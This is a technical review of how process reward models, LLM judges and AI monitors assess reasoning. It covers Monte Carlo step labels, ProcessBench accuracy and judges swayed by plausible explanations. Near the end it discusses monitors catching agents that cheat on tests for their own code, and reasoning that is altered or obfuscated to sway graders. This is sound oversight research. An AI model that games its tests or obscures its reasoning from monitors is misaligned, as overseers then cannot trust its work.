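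4. Compare the eight final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share that are right. The hard label is "correct" if at least one is right and "wrong" if none is.

In the example with the cancelled sixes, all eight completions would probably answer 1/4, so the invalid step would get the best possible label. The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems, where a sound step can be labelled as incorrect because the completing model can't solve the rest.

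More completions would not solve this. Let q be the chance that the completing model reaches the right answer from a given step. If K of N completions succeed, the soft label is K/N, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) gives the usual loss for a predicted score p as

−(K/N) log p − (1 − K/N) log(1 − p).

Averaged over many samples, this loss is lowest when p = q. For hard labels based on eight completions, the best prediction is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. If q is 0.1, this is 0.57, so the step would be labelled "wrong" 43% of the time, whether or not it was sound. More completions make the soft label a more precise estimate of q, but q still only predicts whether the final answer will be right. A reward model that learned either target perfectly would give the cancelled sixes the highest score. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the label records only whether the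 answer is right.

Researchers call a model that predicts future success a value model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the correctness of past steps and the chance of future success could be unrelated. In practice they are related, because many errors lead to a wrong answer. A value model can therefore find some errors, but predicting success does not require it to penalise errors that don't affect the answer.

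A process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels may also reject sound steps on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on hard Monte Carlo labels accepted 28.0% of the sound solutions. The same base model accepted 87.3% after training on PRM800K, the human step labels from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The low figure is expected from a value model, since success on an Olympiad problem can remain unlikely after several sound steps.

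### Accuracy when the answer is right

Zhang and colleagues measured how often eleven reward models identified the wrong step in the 521 solutions with right answers. Nine existing or comparison models averaged between 3.8% and 38.2% across the four datasets. The two models the team released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version, averaged more than 50%. The table shows six of the eleven models. Its "All 521" column is calculated from the figures for the four datasets and counts every solution equally.

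| Reward model | All 521 | Average of the four datasets | GSM8K (7 solutions) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 57.1% | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 21.5% | 27.4% | 42.9% | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 33.4% | 38.2% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
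| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7% | 53.9% | 42.9% | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 65.6% | 58.1% | 28.6% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |

The published averages give each dataset equal weight, so a single solution in GSM8K, which has only seven, moves a model's average by 3.6 points. Skywork-PRM-7B's 27.8% average comes largely from four correct verdicts on GSM8K, and it falls behind EurusPRM-Stage2 when all 521 solutions are weighted equally. The averages also understate the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which found only two of the seven GSM8K errors but about two thirds of the errors in the other datasets.

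Low accuracy on these solutions does not prove that a right answer misled the grader. The grader may be bad at finding errors whatever the answer. To separate the two, one can compare its accuracy on flawed solutions with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures for all flawed solutions make it possible to calculate:

| Reward model | MATH, wrong answer → right answer | OlympiadBench, wrong → right | Omni-MATH, wrong → right |
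|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 20.6% → 9.6% | 8.4% → 4.3% | 5.4% → 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K labels | 47.6% → 50.0% | 37.0% → 31.7% | 30.6% → 28.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% → 26.6% | 19.0% → 14.3% | 14.4% → 13.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 19.0% → 12.8% | 15.4% → 13.7% | 14.0% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% → 68.1% | 58.0% → 48.4% | 54.8% → 56.0% |

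The models in the first two rows share a base model. The one trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier dataset with Monte Carlo labels, found errors at most about half as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. For the one trained on human labels, whether the answer was right made little difference. This supports the claim that Monte Carlo labels teach a model to accept errors that lead to right answers, although the two datasets also contain different solutions. Errors that still lead to a right answer may be subtler than others, but on MATH the model trained on human labels found them about as often as other errors.

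The most striking published figure is the 13.9% that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a separate model, scored on solutions with right answers but wrong steps. It did almost as poorly on solutions with wrong answers, so its low score mainly shows that it can't locate errors.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* offers another explanation for missed errors. Even a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error, so most training labels are positive and the model learns to accept wrong steps too often. This could help explain why the model trained on human labels missed at least half of the errors on all three datasets. It does not explain why the Math-Shepherd labels produced a larger drop when the answer was right.

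### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each reward model gave its lowest score in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Developers often score a whole solution by its lowest step score or by the product of all its step scores, so one low score can decide the result. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions. The two released Qwen models did this much less often. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the other four models had shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome, because the final step usually contains the answer.

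A low final score could instead reflect a real error in the final step. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors in ProcessBench came early, often within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and between the second and sixth on the harder datasets, while the average solution had five to nine steps. Real first errors in the final step are therefore unlikely to account for 40% of the solutions, although ProcessBench contains solutions by many other models. A grader that notices an early error may also give every later step a low score, with the lowest at the end.

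Comparing the graders with one another is more informative, because they all scored the same solutions, including any real errors in the final steps. Those errors could explain the differences between graders only if the Qwen models had missed them, but the Qwen models were much better at locating errors on ProcessBench.

Even so, "more than 40%" overstates how often the final step mattered. Even a sound solution has a lowest score, and scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 put the lowest at the end without suggesting an error. In a six-step solution, the lowest score would fall on the last step about 17% of the time by chance. Zhang and colleagues do not report the size of the drops or separate solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.

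They report that reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels selected right answers best when only the final step's score counted, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product of the step scores or the lowest one. This fits the idea that a Monte Carlo model's final score is a forecast made after seeing the answer. But the model has also seen every step by then, so the score could reflect the steps as well as the answer. In the removal tests described earlier, the 7B Skywork model likewise lost more of its gain when the last half of the steps was removed than when the first half was. A more direct test would change only the final answer in the 521 solutions and see whether the lowest step score changed.

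### What best-of-N rewards

Suppose a reward model must choose between two solutions for simplifying 16/64. One gets 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, and the other correctly divides 16 and 64 by 16 but miscopies the result as 1/5. Best-of-N counts choosing the second as a failure because its final answer is wrong, so a reward model can lose accuracy by penalising the invalid cancellation. This loss grows as the model writing the solutions more often reaches right answers by bad steps.

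Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on four sets of labels. Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A judge, on the team's own solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
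| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench, but the Math-Shepherd labels came last on both. Best-of-8 barely distinguishes the four models, with results spanning 1.6 points, compared with 27.6 on ProcessBench. None of the four matched a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 68.9% at best-of-8, ahead of the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 67.6%. On ProcessBench, however, the outcome model scored 38.9 and the process model 73.5. The outcome model is ten times larger, which may have helped it recognise right answers. A developer who compared the two by best-of-8 alone would choose the outcome model, even though it is much worse at finding errors.

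Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained a value model by giving every step of a solution the label of its final answer. When it chose among answers from six models to the MATH-500 problems, its average accuracy was 73.9%, almost the same as the 74.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On ProcessBench, the value model scored 37.6 and the Qwen model 70.5. (The Qwen team reports 73.5 for its model. The difference is almost entirely on MATH.)

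### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is consensus filtering, which combines Monte Carlo labels with a judge's:

1. Use eight completions per step to find the first step from which none reaches the right answer.
2. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the same solution and identify the first wrong step.
3. Keep the solution only if both methods point to the same step, or both find no error.

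This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three models hardly differed at best-of-8.

In a larger set of three million solutions, hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million solutions that remained afterward. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.4 for a correct step blurs the distinction the model should learn.

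The released Qwen models were trained with hard labels and consensus filtering. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge that helped label its data scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. Requiring the judge to agree with the Monte Carlo labels probably removed many of its mistakes.

However, the filter probably discards most of the right answers with wrong steps. If a judge spots the cancelled sixes but the completions all reach 1/4, the two methods disagree and the example is dropped. If the judge misses the error, both methods label the solution correct and the bad example stays. The filter therefore removes misleading labels but supplies few correct ones for errors that leave the answer right. The Qwen models must have learned mostly from errors that made the answer wrong. Their results on MATH, where the 7-billion-parameter model found errors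 equally often in solutions with right and wrong answers, suggest that this training also helps them find errors that leave the answer right.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a judge in a way that could keep such examples. The judge receives the step, the earlier steps and a continuation that reaches the right answer. It must decide whether the step itself is correct and check whether the continuation repairs an error the step introduced.

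### Outcome labels and step scores in 2026

Researchers still want to avoid the cost of step labels, so in several papers from 2026 they try to get useful step scores from labels for whole responses.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, deliberately trains a reward model to forecast. For a prompt x and the part of a response written so far, y₀…y_k, its score should be

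r(x, y₀…y_k) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₀…y_k],

which is the expected score of the finished response y. Ordinary reward models don't have this property. When they saw only the first half of two responses, they picked the better one 48–60% of the time, compared with 84–94% for complete responses. Nikulkov added two penalties to the training loss, one for differences between each intermediate score and the final score and one for jumps between neighbouring scores. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to as much as 88.9%.

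In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 in place of 8. The new model's score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. A forecast of reward should recover when later text improves the expected reward, even though the error is still there. Nikulkov cautions that the score measures the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. A version trained on mathematics with outcome labels scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, better than Math-Shepherd but below the 56.5 for the Qwen model trained with human labels.

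In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) treat a solution as wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their model gives an error probability after each step. They first took the highest of these as the probability that the whole solution was wrong and trained it against the final answer. The model soon became an outcome reward model, with meaningful scores only at the final step. At that step its input includes the whole solution, so it can predict the label without learning anything about earlier steps.

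To prevent this, they replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Every step gets some weight, but likely errors get more. A larger α spreads the weight more evenly. If the four scores in a solution are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is 0.89 with α = 0.2 and 0.65 with α = 1. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as its base, the model scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same base trained on Monte Carlo labels. Jia and colleagues chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may have raised the model's score slightly.

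They acknowledge that their rule fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, because the flawed solution is then labeled correct. In another experiment, they avoided this problem by taking human step labels from PRM800K and giving each solution a single label based on whether any step was wrong. A smaller model trained on these labels nearly matched one trained on every step label. One label per solution may therefore be enough if it is based on the steps and not just the answer.

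Gan and colleagues combine both kinds of label. Their model estimates the probability αₜ that step t breaks a valid solution and the probability βₜ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability gₜ that the solution is valid after step t is then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ.

If gₜ₋₁ is 0.9, αₜ is 0.2 and βₜ is 0.1, the new value is 0.73. Step labels train the intermediate values, and outcome labels train the last one. Because each value depends on the previous one, the outcome label also affects what the model learns about earlier steps.

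When the researchers removed the step labels, best-of-N accuracy barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.2%, but the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. That is still well above the 37.6 for their ordinary value model, so how a model uses outcome labels matters a great deal. Their outcome data were unusually clean because an earlier filter had removed many doubtful examples.

### Recent ProcessBench scores

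*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares a new process reward model with other models on ProcessBench. The new model writes an analysis of each step before judging it, and it also receives its own earlier verdicts and all the later steps. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. The 4-billion version scored 74.3, the same as GenPRM-7B, an earlier model that also writes an analysis. The comparison omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 in 2025. The highest score listed is 87.9, for OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge. All the general models in the comparison date from 2024, so it doesn't show how well current ones find errors.

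Including the later steps can help a grader recognise that an odd-looking step was a useful detour. But it also means GPRM's input usually includes the final answer even when it grades the first step, so the answer can more easily influence every verdict.

A high overall ProcessBench score doesn't show that a grader can find errors in solutions with right answers. Suppose a grader located every error in solutions with wrong answers, accepted every sound solution, and missed all 521 errors in solutions with right answers. It would average 88.8, higher than o1-mini. The separate accuracy figures do give a minimum for the larger GPRM model. It located 72.5% of the errors on Omni-MATH, where solutions with wrong answers make up only 65.9% of the flawed ones. Even if it located every error in the solutions with wrong answers, it must also have located errors in at least 50 of the 259 flawed solutions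 with right answers, or 19%, and the true figure could be much higher.

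## Judges shown an answer with and without its reasoning

A process reward model has to grade reasoning steps, but many judges only have to say whether the final answer is right, so the reasoning is optional evidence. Tu and colleagues gave ten judges the same answers with and without the reasoning. Most accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning, including more wrong ones, while a few of the strongest accepted fewer. Later experiments attached different reasoning to the same answer. The results suggest that judges do read the reasoning, but it mainly changes how readily they accept an answer, not how well they tell right from wrong.

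### Errors on Natural Questions

Tu and colleagues used 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts), GSM8K and MATH-500. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote the reasoning and the answers. Without writing any reasoning of their own, the judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" if they were not, which counted as a rejection.

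The published error figures are shares of all 500 answers, which makes some errors look rarer than they were. When shown the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 10.2% of all answers on Natural Questions. That is 51 of the 116 right answers, or 44%. The table converts the figures in this way for six of the judges. Its last column estimates how often each judge would be correct on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, by averaging the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected.

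| Judge (without → with reasoning) | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Estimated agreement, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 68% → 60% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 78% → 64% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
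| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of answers when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning, although only 23.2% were right. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges go wrong because reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. In one example, the answering model assigned a Green Day song to the wrong album, then reasoned consistently from that mistake to the wrong person.

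They also conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to judge better, and Claude's higher agreement seems to support this. But Claude mostly became stricter, which raises agreement when 77% of the answers are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its agreement would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only one of the ten judges whose agreement rises by this estimate. But on HotpotQA it too became stricter, rejecting 68% of the right answers when shown the reasoning, up from 38%, and its agreement fell from 78.6% to 76.8%.

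The instruction to say "certain" only when sure may explain some of this strictness. Qwen3-8B's reasoning about when Toyota came to the United States ends on 1958 but includes the correct year, 1957, as the date some sources give. A judge could reasonably become less sure after reading such hesitation, even when the final answer is right.

Tu and colleagues also counted the verdicts that changed. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 170 wrong answers that it had rejected without the reasoning, while Claude accepted only three such answers. On GSM8K, Claude rejected about 70 right answers that it had accepted without the reasoning. It must also have accepted about 92 that it had rejected, since its total number of rejected right answers fell by 22. These counts probably overstate the effect of the reasoning. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, where a model can give different verdicts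 on the same input, so some verdicts would have changed anyway. Repeating the answer-only condition would show how many.

### Sets where most answers are right

Accepting every answer on GSM8K would have given 94.0% agreement, because 470 of the 500 answers were right. When shown the reasoning, six of the ten judges reached between 94.0% and 95.0%, but seven accepted between 25 and 28 of the 30 wrong answers. Claude accepted only 11 of the wrong answers but had the lowest agreement, 70.0%, because it rejected 139 of the right ones.

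Some of the increase in acceptance on GSM8K was justified. A judge that must answer immediately may be unable to solve a word problem with several steps, and the reasoning supplies those steps. Qwen3-8B rejected 112 correct answers without the reasoning and only one with it, but with the reasoning it also lost most of its ability to catch errors.

Tu and colleagues therefore also tested six judges on 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Accepting everything would score 50% here.

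| Judge (without → with reasoning) | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% → 57.9% | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% → 56.4% | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% → 63.6% | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% → 56.4% | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% → 90.0% | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% → 62.1% | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 |

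Agreement fell for five of the six judges, though by only two or three answers for Claude and DeepSeek. The result for the exception, Llama 3.1 8B, is hard to trust because seeing the reasoning raised its pass rate on this subset from 77.1% to 83.6% but lowered it across all 500 problems from 92.2% to 83.6%.

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge gains no advantage by accepting everything. But a judge that can solve the problems can still get every verdict right from the answer alone, so this set is not balanced in the way that the sets researchers built for image questions are.

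### Reasoning from a stronger model

Claude's higher agreement on Natural Questions depended on which model wrote the reasoning. The table shows the three strongest judges' agreement with the truth for answers from four models.

| Model that wrote the answers | Answers that were right | GPT-4o (without → with reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
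| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 73.6% → 70.2% | 62.8% → 61.8% | 77.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 74.6% → 72.0% | 64.0% → 67.4% | 73.0% → 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 88.0% → 51.6% | 80.4% → 49.0% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

DeepSeek's reasoning made all three judges much worse at judging its answers. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%, and it also rejected more right answers (22%, up from 8%). Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

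That is a likely explanation, but the answers themselves must also have differed, because even Llama 3.1 8B judged 77.8% of DeepSeek's bare answers correctly, compared with 38.6% of Qwen3-8B's. Claude's verdicts on bare answers are also puzzling, since it accepted 43.0% of the answers from Qwen3-8B but only 14.0% of those from Qwen3-14B, which was right more often. The collapse with DeepSeek's reasoning is too large and consistent to be explained by such oddities, but the smaller differences in the table deserve less weight.

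A preference for its own work probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's fall, since GPT-4o and Claude fell by about as much. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when acting as an outside judge given the same kind of answers and reasoning.

### Irrelevant and false statements

To find out what in the reasoning affects judges, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to it, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some or all of the statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The answers, again from Qwen3-8B, stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted when the statements came at the start of the reasoning.

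| Judge | Answer alone | Unedited reasoning | Four true statements added | One of the four false | All four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 87% | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 85% | 75% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

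For most judges, the interruption mattered more than whether the statements were true. Adding true statements lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by 30 points, and making them all false lowered it by another 13. GPT-4o accepted more answers when all the statements were false than when all were true. (The prompt printed for the "all false" condition still calls the Pacific the largest ocean, so that condition may have contained one true statement.)

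The judges relied on the reasoning, but not always sensibly. DeepSeek accepted only 1% of the answers when 44.8% were right, rejecting nearly every right answer because of facts about oceans and bones. The position of these facts also mattered. When they came at the end, Qwen3-8B accepted 86.0% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%.

Tu and colleagues attribute the effect of the true statements to fluency, but the statements are fluent and make the reasoning less relevant instead. A judge may also treat a system as less reliable if it starts its reasoning about a pop song with the boiling point of water. Adding true statements of the same length that are relevant to the question would help separate these explanations. The false statements were also irrelevant, so this experiment doesn't show whether judges notice a false step on which the answer depends.

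### Different reasoning for the same answer

Removing the reasoning changes both how much text a judge sees and what the text says. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated the two by keeping the answer fixed and varying the explanation. They gave 14 judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of the questions correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges always saw the image, the question and the answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The explanation came in one of several forms:

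- the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with the answer
- a justification that it wrote afterwards, when told the answer
- filler that would suit any question, such as a remark that "several key visual elements stand out"
- reasoning taken from another question in the same field

To analyse the verdicts, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones from how willing it is to accept an answer. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

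d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong better. A higher c means that it is stricter. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in strictness (c) | Change in discrimination (d′) |
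|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Later justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The judges must have responded to the content of the explanations, because filler hardly affected them, while the original reasoning made them more lenient and reasoning from another question made all 14 stricter. None of the three clearly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The confidence intervals for the changes in d′ all include zero, although the interval for the original reasoning extends to +0.31, so a modest improvement is possible.

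One probable reason is that an explanation usually supports its answer whether or not the answer is right. A judge that checks only whether the two fit together therefore becomes more lenient towards both right and wrong answers. A justification written afterwards had nearly the same effect as the original reasoning, so it seems to matter little which of the two the judge is shown.

Two judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by almost the same amount with the original reasoning, the later justification and the filler, so whether the text supported the answer seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when it was shown an explanation. But its d′ rose by 0.29 with filler and by only 0.22 with the original reasoning, so the content of the reasoning is unlikely to be what helped.

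By the same formulas, Claude's c on Natural Questions rose from −0.37 to 0.64 when it saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning, while its d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59. DeepSeek's d′ also fell, from 1.49 to 1.40. With only 116 right answers, these falls could be due to chance, but neither judge's discrimination improved as its agreement rose.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people also rated wrong answers as more plausible after reading a model's argument for them, and less plausible after reading an argument against them.

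Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested how well a judge ranks answers when their reasoning is removed or swapped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked eight candidates for each question, in 713 sets where the right answers were in the minority. Its score was how often it placed a right answer above a wrong one, with 0.5 expected by chance. The judge scored 0.684 with answers and reasoning, 0.654 with answers alone and 0.655 with reasoning alone. When each candidate was shown with another candidate's reasoning, the score fell to 0.482.

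Adding the reasoning to the answers improved the judge's ranking score by only 0.03, but swapping the reasoning between candidates removed all of the judge's ability to rank them. Ji and colleagues conclude that the judge relies on the match between reasoning and answer, but the result shows only that the ranking depended on the reasoning. A judge that ranked candidates by the reasoning alone would also fall to about 0.5, because each piece of reasoning would now count towards a different candidate.

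### Predicting verdicts from surface features

If a simple program can predict a judge's verdicts without following the reasoning, the judge may not be following it either. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. Judges saw two models' full solutions to a mathematics problem and decided whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict these verdicts, some using only how often words appeared in the solutions and others using only sequences of parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective.

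For the four largest judges, the classifiers predicted 71–76% of the verdicts from word frequencies and 69–73% from parts of speech. The judges chose "both correct", one of four possible verdicts, for 50–55% of the pairs, so always predicting that verdict would have been right about half the time. The surface features improved on that baseline by roughly 15 to 25 points.

Stephan and colleagues infer that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning. This goes too far, for the same reason that a hypothesis-only baseline can't show that a model ignores the premise. Words can reveal how hard a problem is, and a judge that checked every step would still say "both correct" more often for easy problems. Good solutions may also differ in style from bad ones. A useful control would be to predict the *true* labels from the same features. If the classifiers did equally well at that, their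 success would be little evidence of how the judges reached their verdicts.

Their comparison of strong and weak models gives better evidence that something other than correctness influences the verdict. When exactly one solution was correct, the judges were right much more often if it came from the stronger model. Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict in 94.6% of 1,655 cases where Qwen 2.5 14B was right and Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but in only 14.5% of 62 cases where Gemma was right and Llama's own solution was wrong.

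Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly. But Gemma solved only 7% of these competition problems, and some of its rare right answers may have come with poor reasoning. A judge that rejected such a solution because of its reasoning would be marked wrong, even though it had read the reasoning properly.

### The reasons judges give

Tu and colleagues had their judges give a verdict immediately, but judges may do better if they reason first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. On hard comparisons, many weaker judges also got worse, but a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly. But reasoning first does not seem to stop plausible explanations from influencing judges. When Cai and colleagues had their judges reason before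 rating an answer, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

A judge's own reasoning also makes it possible to compare its stated reasons with good ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took 1,000 cases in which experts had compared two responses and explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, between three and seven per case. The judges then listed five reasons and gave a verdict. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the experts' points, using each reason at most once, and scored each match from 0 to 1. The final measure, which the paper calls rationale consistency, is

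RC = average over cases of (total score of the best matching / number of expert points).

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the response that kept to the limit and named the product, although it omitted another requested idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose that response. o3 cited the length, the product name missing from the other response, and the omitted idea, matching three of the experts' four points. o3-mini listed the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and matched none of the experts' points.

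The two models were about equally accurate overall, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the reasons are bad, because a judge can find a real flaw that the experts did not mention. The praise for merely claiming in a heading to respect the limit is clearly a bad reason, though, and checking only the verdict would have missed it.

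Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing the response that people preferred, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons in which it praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so that the model got a high reward only if it did well on both, and rationale consistency rose to 0.37. The training rewarded something close to this measure, so the improvement in accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult judgements, is a better sign. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% there, compared with 70.0% after training on verdicts alone.

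Even when a judge's reasons match the experts', those reasons may not have determined its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. An experimenter could measure how much a verdict depends on the listed reasons by editing them before the judge gives its verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

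## Monitors shown reasoning, actions or both

A monitor has to decide whether an AI system did something it shouldn't have, such as cheating on the tests for its own code, while a judge of answers only has to decide whether an answer is right. The monitor can look for evidence in the system's actions, its reasoning or both. Researchers compare these by giving a monitor the same episodes with only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. This comparison measures how much the reasoning helps, but it doesn't show how the monitor uses it.

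### What the three scores leave open

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 episodes. A monitor catches 12 of them from the actions alone and 16 when it also has the reasoning, an uplift of four. At least four verdicts changed, but as many as 12 could have, if the monitor caught eight new episodes and missed four that it had caught before. If the monitor also catches 16 from the reasoning alone, it may be ignoring the actions when it has both, or the actions may add nothing new.

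*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured reliance instead, by keeping AI agents' actions fixed, and found that altered reasoning alone changed judges' verdicts.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) contains an early comparison of monitors. Anwar and colleagues cite it as a case where a monitor that read the reasoning outperformed one that read the output. This is puzzling if the monitor is looking for code that bypasses its tests, because the code alone should be enough to tell.

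### What a perfect monitor would need

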